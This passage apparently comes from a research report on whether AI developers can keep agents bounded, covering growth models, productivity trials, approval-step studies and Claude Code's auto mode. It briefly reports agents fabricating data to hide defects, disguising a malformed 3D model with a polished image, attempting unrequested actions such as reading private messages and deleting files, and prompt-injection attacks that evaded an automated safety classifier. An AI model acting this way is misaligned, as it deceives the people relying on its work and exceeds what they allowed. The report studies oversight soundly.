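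Sytsma also treats AI and human labour as perfect substitutes, so with enough agents, Agent World could keep growing without any people at work. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume instead that production depends on many tasks that all have to be done, so the scarcest ones limit total output. They call these tasks "weak links". With two equally important tasks, for example, a tenfold increase in one would multiply output by 5.5 if the tasks were perfect substitutes. If they were weak links with a moderate degree of dependence between them, output would be multiplied by 1.8, and even an infinite amount of the first task could only double it.

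When Jones and Tonetti project historical patterns of automation forward, annual US growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In a more extreme version, where AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Most of the benefit arrives when the last weak links disappear. A rule that keeps a person in charge of some step may therefore reduce this benefit only slightly while people still do many other steps, but greatly once that step is the only one left. The office review example in the previous section shows the same pattern on a smaller scale.

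Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. They measured which tasks became automated, and when, by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call this measure "heroic". Even as a rough figure, the estimate suggests that a limit can have little economic effect when a developer adopts it and cause very large losses decades later.

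Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate much faster growth in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* With software research fully automated and 5% automation elsewhere, their model reaches a singularity, meaning growth that accelerates without limit, within six years. Better AI speeds up research across the economy, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough. They disagree with Jones and Tonetti largely about how quickly machines will take over the remaining human tasks, which past data cannot settle.

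Finally, Sytsma assumes that agents are safe and that the economy adapts to them without unemployment, unrest or energy shortages. These assumptions matter for a decision about bounded AI because people mostly propose limits out of doubt that agents will be safe. Higher GDP also may not mean that people are better off. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either consumer goods or copies of themselves. If buyers cannot tell good machines from ones that copy themselves too fast, the fast copiers take over. Economic activity continues, but all of it is AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero.

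### Research or ordinary work

Sytsma also examined whether an economy could use some agents and still get most of the benefit. When AI agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, Agent World grew only slightly faster than Tool World. When they made up more than 90%, its growth rate in 2045 was far higher, though different passages of the study put the gap at 15, 25 or 30 percentage points. Sytsma suggests that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the gains, in which case a compromise between tools and agents would still give up most of the extra growth.

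The runs do not establish that, because nobody in the model chooses the share of AI researchers. That share is high when hardware is plentiful and runs many agents, and those conditions also fill the rest of the economy with artificial workers. A run with 95% AI researchers would have grown quickly partly because of those workers. The study does not report an experiment that caps AI researchers in such an economy at, for example, half of the total, which would be needed to measure how much a limit would slow growth.

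The model may also exaggerate what huge numbers of researchers can do, because it assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of new ideas at any given level of knowledge. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects that research speeds up only as far as people can divide it into separate tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Its author still expects automated research to cause a technological explosion, but thinks it implausible that the work can be divided without limit.

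Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that most of AI's value will come from research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they estimate that research and development (R&D) accounts for only about 20% of the growth in American output per hour since 1988. Private and public R&D each added about 0.2 percentage points a year, out of total growth of 1.9%. Investment in capital explains around half of the growth, and better management and learning on the job explain much of the rest. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D, so there is far more ordinary work to automate.

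Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that these data may understate the effect of research. But even when they assume that R&D causes all growth in technology, they find that a given percentage increase in R&D spending raises output only half as much as the same percentage increase in labour. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the wider literature in 2025, similarly conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

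If this is right, companies would gain most by relaxing limits on agents that browse websites, operate business software and do office work. Erdil and Barnett expect AI companies to earn more from such products than from systems that help scientists, partly because most of the benefit of R&D goes to people outside the firm that pays for it. A promise not to build autonomous researchers would then sacrifice relatively little revenue. Davidson and colleagues' result suggests the opposite, since in their model software research drives the explosion.

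### How much safety would justify restraint

Sytsma estimates how large the other benefits of Tool World, such as greater safety, would have to be to make up for the output lost to the growth gap. Over the whole period to 2045, they would have to total between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP, with later years discounted at 8% a year. Spread evenly over twenty years at the same discount rate, that is between 12% and 29% of 2025 GDP each year. The lower figures apply to a cautious planner, who gives less weight to the few runs with explosive growth. If the growth gap continued after 2045, the total would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

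Sytsma calls the threshold "relatively modest", given that a catastrophe could cost far more. The study does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is or how much Tool World would reduce the chance of one. In the median run, if the date when agents can start copying themselves comes a year earlier, the gain is worth about 60% of annual GDP, or 5% for each month. A few months' pause for safety work would thus cost much less than giving up agents until 2045, while a two-year pause would cost about as much as the low end of the range for restraint.

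Jones had already weighed growth against catastrophe in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year of use. Americans value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption, so the risk costs them the equivalent of 6% of consumption, less than the 10% they gain. At a 2% risk the cost is 12%, and they should stop at once. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up", but they show that a small change in risk can reverse the decision.

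People also value their lives more as they get richer, so the gains from AI eventually stop justifying further risk. How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. With a 1% annual risk of extinction, people should in this case use AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction overall. When γ is 2, satisfaction has a ceiling, and they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

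In a second model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt the technology. The table gives the highest chance of extinction they should accept.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If the satisfaction people get from wealth has an upper limit, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk. Longer lives justify much more risk, because people are then trading one risk of death against another.

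Jones compares powerful AI with ordinary growth, not with AI tools. If Sytsma's mean growth rates for the two worlds lasted forever, Jones's formula would give a cutoff of roughly 4% when γ is 2. Agents would then be worth having only if they added less than that to the chance of extinction. The much higher cutoffs in the last column would apply only if agents found cures that people using AI tools could not. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones adds that weak links delay the gains from AI but may make the dangers arrive sooner, because an attacker can do great damage by breaking just one link, such as the financial system.

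### What society gains and what a firm gains

All these calculations include everyone's gains and losses, as a planner would, but a developer's commercial incentive to break a commitment comes only from its own.

Suppose an agent is worth $100 more per job to a customer than a tool and costs $10 more to run. Society gains $90 on each job. A developer with no rivals can charge almost $100 extra and keep nearly all of that gain. If several developers sell equally good agents, competition pushes the extra charge down towards $10, and customers keep the $90. A developer that sells only the tool would then have to price each job $90 below what it costs to run to keep its customers.

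Competition can therefore make agents barely profitable and still make it ruinous for a developer to refuse to sell them. The incentive to relax a limit is the difference between what a developer earns with agents and what it earns without them, and growth models do not estimate that difference. Harm to other people does not reduce the incentive unless the developer has to pay for it. If each job also did $95 of damage to strangers, society would lose $5 on it, but the developer would earn the same amount.

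The incentive to automate can also be smaller than the gain to society. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the data that firms collect on one task help to automate others. Because of these spillovers, the market can automate more slowly than is best for society. Catalini and colleagues expect the opposite where firms don't check their agents' work, because measured output can then rise while its real value to people falls. Which effect is larger probably varies by industry.

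A single developer's promise would not create Tool World. If one company sells only tools while its rivals sell agents, the economy still gets most of the growth, and most of the cost of the promise falls on that company and its investors. The safety benefit is also smaller, because the rivals' agents are still in use. Sytsma's figures are closer to what a government would face if it could ban agents throughout its economy. It would give up tax revenue as well as growth, and might fear that a rival country would pull ahead, a possibility that Sytsma's model leaves out. Such a government has its own reasons to reject a ban or to press developers to loosen their limits.

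## Experiments comparing AI agents with supervised assistants

Both the theory and the growth models assume that AI does more valuable work when people let it act on its own. Few researchers have tested this directly by giving some workers an agent and others an assistant that leaves each action to them, then comparing the results. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reviews economists' research on AI and productivity, and describes every study it covers as a test of tools that complete code or hold conversations.

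Supervised assistants are the baseline that agents have to improve on. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) summarises three field experiments with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Access to an AI assistant raised the number of tasks the developers completed by 26%.

Randomised trials give the best evidence on agents because they assign tools to people at random. Before-and-after comparisons can cover far more people, but those who adopt agents may differ from those who don't. Benchmarks usually score agents working alone, so they measure what agents can do, not what a firm gains by removing their supervisors.

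### The same programmers with both tools

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison, but it is small. Its participants were 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code and answers questions. Each student spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an agent that can edit files, run programs and fix its own errors. The order was random, and both sessions used the same type of task.

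Students solved 25% of tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with the agent. A correct solution took 25.1 minutes of the student's time with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with the agent. Including the time the agent worked by itself, a correct solution took 27.9 minutes, so the agent did not finish sooner. The student was working for about 45% of that time. By the Amdahl's law reasoning in Gwern's essay, even an instantaneous agent would make the whole job only about 2.2 times as fast unless the student also did less.

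The students said that the more autonomous agent took less mental effort and let them do things they could not have done before, but they were no more satisfied with it and, on balance, would rather have kept using Copilot. Slightly more than half understood Copilot's output better, although that difference could be due to chance. One student complained that the agent had created ten files of more than 1,000 lines each.

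None of the students had used a coding agent before, which may have put OpenHands at a disadvantage, but three of the study's four authors list an affiliation with All Hands AI, the company that develops it. The time comparison also leaves out everyone who failed, so it covers a different mix of people and tasks for each tool.

People who delegate more work to an agent may also lose the ability to judge it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent to complete a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often divided the task into parts and checked each one, and they finished less as a result. The participants chose how much to delegate, so some of the invalid answers may reflect weaker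 skills rather than delegation. Still, the study suggests why counting completed tasks can overstate an agent's performance. A programmer can often run code to see whether it works, but a flawed statistical analysis may look sound.

### Experienced developers

The best-known randomised trial in this field is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation organisation METR. Sixteen developers worked on projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had saved them 20% of their time.

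This result comes from a trial that compared AI with no AI, though it is sometimes treated as evidence against agents. The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that they worked with the agent interactively rather than leaving it to work alone. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time cleaning up its code. For these developers, supervising a mediocre agent took more time than the agent saved. The trial had no group using a less supervised agent, so it can't show whether one would have saved them time or left more errors in the code.

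METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), developers who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, although the data are consistent with a range from 38% less time to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with a plausible range from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. The withheld tasks and refusals show that many developers now value AI enough to turn down paid work without it. However, in the first trial,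 developers' beliefs about AI's effect differed from the measured effect by 39 percentage points, so their enthusiasm is not a reliable measure of how much AI helps.

### Firms and programmers that adopted agents

To measure the effect of Cursor making its agent the default mode, Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago compared organisations that already used Cursor with organisations that did not use it during the study. *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a summary by Schulz on Cursor's website, reports that the organisations already using Cursor merged 39% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review), relative to the trend in the other group. The share of changes that teams later reversed did not rise significantly, and the rate of bug fixes fell slightly.

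This relaxation seems to have helped customers without measured harm. But the organisations that used Cursor were not a random sample, and any better AI models added to the product during the same months would also have helped them. Counting reversals also misses faults that nobody notices. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor and found a short-term gain in speed but a long-term increase in code complexity, which a study of the first few months could miss.

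In the largest study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared AI tools with different degrees of autonomy. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, which are saved bundles of changes, by 40%. Adding an agent that the developer supervises as it works brought the total increase to 140%, and adding one that works alone until it has finished brought it to 180%.

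These figures are all relative to having no AI, so a developer who made 100 commits without it would make 140 with autocomplete, 240 with the supervised agent and 280 with the autonomous agent. The supervised agent therefore increased output by 71% over autocomplete, and the autonomous agent increased it by a further 17%. On this measure, a company that sold supervised agents but refused to sell autonomous ones would give up only a small part of the gain. But autonomous agents were new when the data were collected, and developers may have been trying them on only a few tasks.

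The gains were much smaller for finished products. Supervised agents increased lines of code by 741% but software releases by only 20%. Together, the tools raised releases by 30%, but MIT Sloan notes that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, which cannot release software themselves. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose but people's total use of new apps did not.

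Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a version of the weak-links model from the previous section. People still have to review changes and decide what to release, and more code cannot easily replace that work. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that code could not replace human effort at all. At that elasticity, if 1% more code initially raised output at the next stage by 0.5%, even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

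Autonomy may therefore bring little commercial reward while people still control the later stages, but much more to the first firm that automates those stages too. The model cannot estimate how that would affect quality, because it assumes that AI output has no value until someone reviews it.

### A supervised agent in customer service

Outside programming, the strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in August 2024. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* that 302 customer service workers supervised an agent that answered routine enquiries, while 345 others handled every chat themselves. The two groups dealt with about 680,000 chats in total, of which 5.8% were routine enough for the agent.

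Routine chats became 16.8% shorter in the group with the agent. Customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, but they rated these chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Workers in this group also did slightly better on the chats they still handled themselves, which became 1.8% shorter and were rated 0.09 points higher. Wang and colleagues found that these workers switched between chats less often, so the agent seems to have freed some of their attention.

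A person took over from the agent in 65% of its chats, and the results depended heavily on when and why. The table compares the agent's chats with similar chats that people handled from the start.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length of chat | Customer rating | Customers returning with the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35% | 65% shorter | 0.86 lower | No clear change |
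| Software flagged a technical problem and a worker took over | 44% | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| A worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower | 3 points fewer (weak evidence) |
| Software flagged an upset customer and a worker took over | 9% | 41% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points more |

When the agent could not solve a technical problem, human help preserved quality, although the chat took longer than if a person had handled it from the start. Help that came after a customer had become upset made little difference. Workers in those chats wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions, perhaps because they thought it was too late to fix the chat. Wang and colleagues conclude that people need to step in earlier.

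Chats were not randomly assigned to the rows, so the upset customers may have had harder problems to begin with. The pay scheme may also have discouraged workers from putting effort into difficult routine chats, because their pay for routine chats depended on volume, while they earned a quality bonus on the chats they handled themselves.

Alibaba began giving the agent to all its workers the day after the trial ended, despite the lower ratings. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a trial with 5,940 new employees in which Alibaba had already tested an assistant that suggested replies for workers to send. The two trials involved different workers in different months, so comparing their results would not isolate the effect of autonomy. Isolating that effect would have required randomly assigning workers to the agent or the assistant within a single trial.

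### Agents working alone

Agents working without supervision still fail at most complete freelance jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives agents real projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result as readily as a professional's work. The 240 projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page.

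The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Part of the rise may come from a better set-up. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised the work and sent it back for revision.

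At a success rate of 15.8%, an unsupervised agent may not save a client money. An average project was worth about $583, so the agent would produce about $92 of acceptable work per attempt. The computing budget for Fable 5 was up to $150 per project. If each attempt used the full budget, the agent would have to succeed about 26% of the time to cover its computing costs, and the client would still have to pay someone to find the good results. This is a rough estimate because many attempts may cost less than the limit, and success rates may differ between cheap and expensive projects. A modest improvement in price or success rate would also be enough to reverse the result.

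The benchmark gives some of the clearest evidence that human review catches failures that automated review misses. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. The automated judge then passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the three-dimensional model it was supposed to show was malformed, and a judge had to open the model to notice. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), which compared agents and people on tasks such as data analysis, writing and design, also found that agents produced worse work and often hid its defects by fabricating data.

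The index does not test how well agents perform with some human help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which agents performed better when people could steer them than when they worked alone. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's tasks are too well defined and self-contained for even a much higher score to show that agents could replace a professional.

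### Whether people catch what they are asked to approve

The value of an approval step depends on how people respond to requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

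One group approved or refused each of the agent's actions. In another, an AI model approved some actions and referred the rest to the person. The last group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing whether the agent could do each one always, never or only with permission.

| | Person decides every action | AI model refers some actions | Person sets rules first |
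|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests for approval | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the person was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Even people who saw every action allowed two in five of the unrequested ones. About a third let the agent delete the timesheet, and a similar share let it read private messages. The rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because people chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the requests. They may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous actions, though Yan did not test this. All three groups reported a similar sense of control.

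Some approvals were probably not mistakes. Most people in every group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but might have been welcome. No real money or files were at risk, so participants may have been less careful than they would be at home. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment, which makes comparisons with that group less secure. After a correction for multiple tests, only the difference between the rules group and the group that decided every action remained statistically significant.

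The first two columns of the table are more useful to a developer deciding which approval steps to keep. The AI model referred all seven unrequested actions to the person and let through eight actions, all of which the tasks required. Asking people about those eight as well could not have blocked any unrequested action, but it took time and gave people eight more chances to refuse something they needed. This supports replacing universal approval with selective approval, provided the model selects well. Yan cites another test in which automated permission systems missed some dangerous actions when instructions were ambiguous.

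People supervising more specialised work catch only some of the errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) tracked who introduced, caught and fixed each error when a person and several AI agents ran three X-ray experiments. The person caught 12% of the specialist agents' errors in the first two experiments and 26% in the third. In one case, the person noticed that the measurements were 0.05 millimetres apart when the settings allowed steps of 0.01, which led an agent to correct the underlying program. The agents caught many of the other errors themselves. These figures exclude any errors that nobody caught.

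In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a redesigned view of an agent's work made people more confident in their judgements but not more accurate. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval may reflect tiredness and pressure to deliver rather than trust.

Before a company changes an approval step, it can measure how well reviewers catch an agent's mistakes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends mixing incorrect proposals with real ones, blocking the incorrect ones from taking effect, and counting how many the reviewers notice. If reviewers approve nearly everything, the agent already has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy states. That result could justify removing the step or redesigning it, and a company under commercial pressure will find removal cheaper.

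### Where supervision still pays

Most of these results will soon be out of date. The Alibaba trial tested an agent from 2024, METR's estimate for the same developers moved from a slowdown to a probable gain within a year, and the top score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in even less time. Findings about people's attention may last longer than findings about an agent's skill, because better models do not reduce reviewers' fatigue.

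Rare, serious errors are a more lasting problem, since few of these studies are large enough to detect them and none estimates their cost. If a trial of 800 tasks recorded no serious failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 270. At $100,000 per failure, the expected loss could be as much as $375 per task, far more than the $50 check in the earlier review example. A developer that cites a productivity trial as proof that an approval step is unnecessary is relying on evidence that could not have revealed the rare, serious errors that are the main reason to keep that step.

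Programming studies have measured little benefit from approving each small step when the agent works on a separate copy of the code and can test its own changes. In the studies by Sarkar and by Demirer and colleagues, people still reviewed code before release, so the results don't support dropping that review.

Supervision is also worthwhile in freelance and analytical work, where most unsupervised results are still unacceptable and the faults can be hard to see. In customer service, it helps when a person takes over a technical problem early. For routine enquiries that the agent can finish, human supervision seems to do little to improve the chance of solving the problem, but customers like the service less without it, and a firm has to decide how much that matters.

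The evidence is scarcest for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, where mistakes are hardest to undo. Yan's participants stopped more than half of the unrequested actions when the system asked them about each one. Approval therefore gave real protection in that simulation, but it let through far too many actions to be the only safeguard. A spending limit or a delay before deletion would not depend on the user's attention, and a developer could add either without making its agent ask more questions.

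## What usage records and surveys show about demand for autonomy

Researchers decide how much autonomy an agent gets in an experiment, but in the market a developer sets a default that customers can often change. Product documents and usage records therefore give evidence of which approval steps companies kept and how many customers chose to work without them.

### How the approval steps changed

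OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 as a chatbot and added agentic features later. Staufer and colleagues document that, by the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offered products that differed widely in when they stopped to wait for a person.

| Kind of product | Examples | What needed a person's agreement at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | Every new round of work, because the assistant took one set of actions and waited for the next prompt |
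| Agent within a chat service | ChatGPT Agent | Sensitive steps, such as paying at a checkout |
| Coding agent | Claude Code | Steps such as editing files and running commands |
| Agent that a business configures | Google Gemini Enterprise, OpenAI AgentKit | Often nothing, once an event such as a new email had started the agent |

Browser agents that required approval did so only before high-risk steps, such as logging in or paying. Some products, including ChatGPT Agent and OpenAI's Atlas browser, also had a "watch mode" for supervising critical actions live. Perplexity's Comet browser had no comparable approval steps and ran until it finished, so a customer annoyed by OpenAI's checkout approval could already switch to Comet.

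During 2026, automated review began to replace human approval. By July, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had "Auto-review" and "Full Access" modes. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in "auto mode" from 14 August unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another setting.

In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones) checks each action before it runs and is meant to block those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product returns to manual approval.

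Anthropic left auto mode optional for large companies at first, to give their administrators time to review it. In late October it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on the individual and team plans. Customers can still approve each action themselves, but they now have to select that option.

### What users chose while approval was the default

The most detailed record of how much autonomy people allow AI agents is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. It draws on interactive use of Claude Code, where the company can follow whole sessions, and on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers built on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message.

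New users of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Manual approval was the default throughout, so someone had to switch it off in each case. The figures are therefore better evidence of demand than they would be if automatic approval had been the default.

Part of the rise may come from some users dropping out. People who dislike working with an unsupervised agent are likely to quit well before their 750th session, which would raise the average among experienced users even if nobody changed their habits.

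Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It has declined somewhat since. Anthropic suggests that this is because the user base doubled, which changed the mix of work, and because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined tasks.

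Running time rose smoothly across new model releases, so Anthropic infers that its models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them. Records of its own staff's use are consistent with that. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But running time is a rough measure of autonomy, because it also depends on the model's speed and the task's difficulty.

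Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to monitoring the work. But people who have turned approval off can object only by interrupting, so the extra interruptions may replace refusals without adding any supervision.

Users mostly interrupted over the quality of the work. In 32% of cases the user supplied a correction or missing technical context, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many experienced users evidently stay involved, but the interruption rate doesn't show whether they would notice a harmful command in time.

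Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it stopped more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses limit autonomy without tiring the user, but they depend on the model detecting its own uncertainty. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

The sample of tool calls gives a broader view, although nearly half of it was software engineering. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, and Anthropic could not tell which were real and which were part of a test. Claude classified the actions, and manual checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true level of supervision was probably lower.

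Anthropic concludes that governments should not require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but it also published supporting evidence when it changed the default.

### Whether the automated check protects people as well

By the summer of 2026, many Claude Code users were already avoiding requests for approval. Users accepted 97% of the program's permission requests, and a quarter of sessions began in a mode that bypassed permissions. 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told the program not to ask again about a type of command. Anthropic therefore compared auto mode with the supervision people actually gave.

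It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The automated check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. Requiring their approval for every action in addition to auto mode would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers might have been more careful if their own code had been at risk, though. The people in Yan's simulation caught a much larger share of unrequested actions.

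Simon Willison, who writes a widely read software blog, accepts that constantly asking users to confirm actions does not lead to safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test that danger. None of 720 attempted attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran with permissions bypassed, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for safety, tested auto mode with harder attacks built to find its weaknesses. The check missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

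Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes and may have been doing different work, so the automated check may explain only part of the gap.

For Claude Code, this evidence suggests a relaxation rather than erosion. Anthropic published its tests a week before the change, and the new safeguard blocked dangerous commands far more often than the people it replaced. But Anthropic ran or commissioned all the tests, and it compared auto mode only with a weak form of review. Asking people fewer and better questions might have worked better. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they think harder about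 a whole plan than about one command.

The case for the October change is weaker. Anthropic says it used its findings to improve auto mode in all its products, but it published data only for Claude Code, and people use its other apps for work where mistakes are harder to undo. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Delegation outside coding

People delegate more in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat service and Cowork, an agent for a wider range of users, even when the underlying model is the same. In the June report of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) rated how much users left for Claude to decide, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The rating was higher in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The average gap was 0.37 points.

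About two thirds of this gap came from people handing over more of the work on similar tasks. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt.

Claude Code users more often chose the most capable models, but that does not explain the difference, because a gap of 0.26 points remained among conversations served by Anthropic's Sonnet models. People who write blog posts in a coding tool are probably unusual, so the product may not explain the whole difference either. Even so, a developer can't easily claim that better models force it to offer more autonomy, because much depends on the product it builds around the model.

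In a sample from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found slightly more collaborative use, in which the AI complements a person's abilities, than in earlier reports. This use rose both in the chat service and among customers who reach the models through their own software. Around the same time, Claude Code users with more experience were switching approval off more often. Demand for autonomy is therefore uneven, and how people use coding agents may be a poor guide to what accountants or teachers will want.

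The June report also found that people were more involved when the work was better paid. Chat and Cowork conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those from the worst-paid third, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much in each turn. This is encouraging for a developer of bounded AI, because customers with valuable work may want more from an AI without wanting to do less themselves. However, the comparison leaves out Claude Code, where people delegate most.

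### Buyers with little safety information

Some customers might choose a less autonomous or better-tested agent if they could compare products, but they rarely can. The AI Agent Index website lists 13 agents at what it calls frontier levels of autonomy, but only four of the 30 agents in the index have a published safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it. According to Staufer and colleagues, these are ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

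Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the index's 240 safety entries (eight per agent). The gaps were largest for business agents (66% of entries) and browser agents (60%), and smaller for chat products (44%). Business and browser agents also reach the highest levels of autonomy, so safety information is scarcest for the agents that people supervise least. Comet had the highest level of autonomy in the index and no documented outside testing. The researchers also found no documented way to stop four agents that run by themselves, including HubSpot's.

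A developer may test its agent thoroughly and publish nothing, but buyers then cannot reward it for its caution.

The index cannot measure how far the whole market has moved towards autonomy, because it includes only systems with at least an intermediate level of autonomy. It excludes tools that never act, even if they sell well.

### What longer runs are worth to the seller

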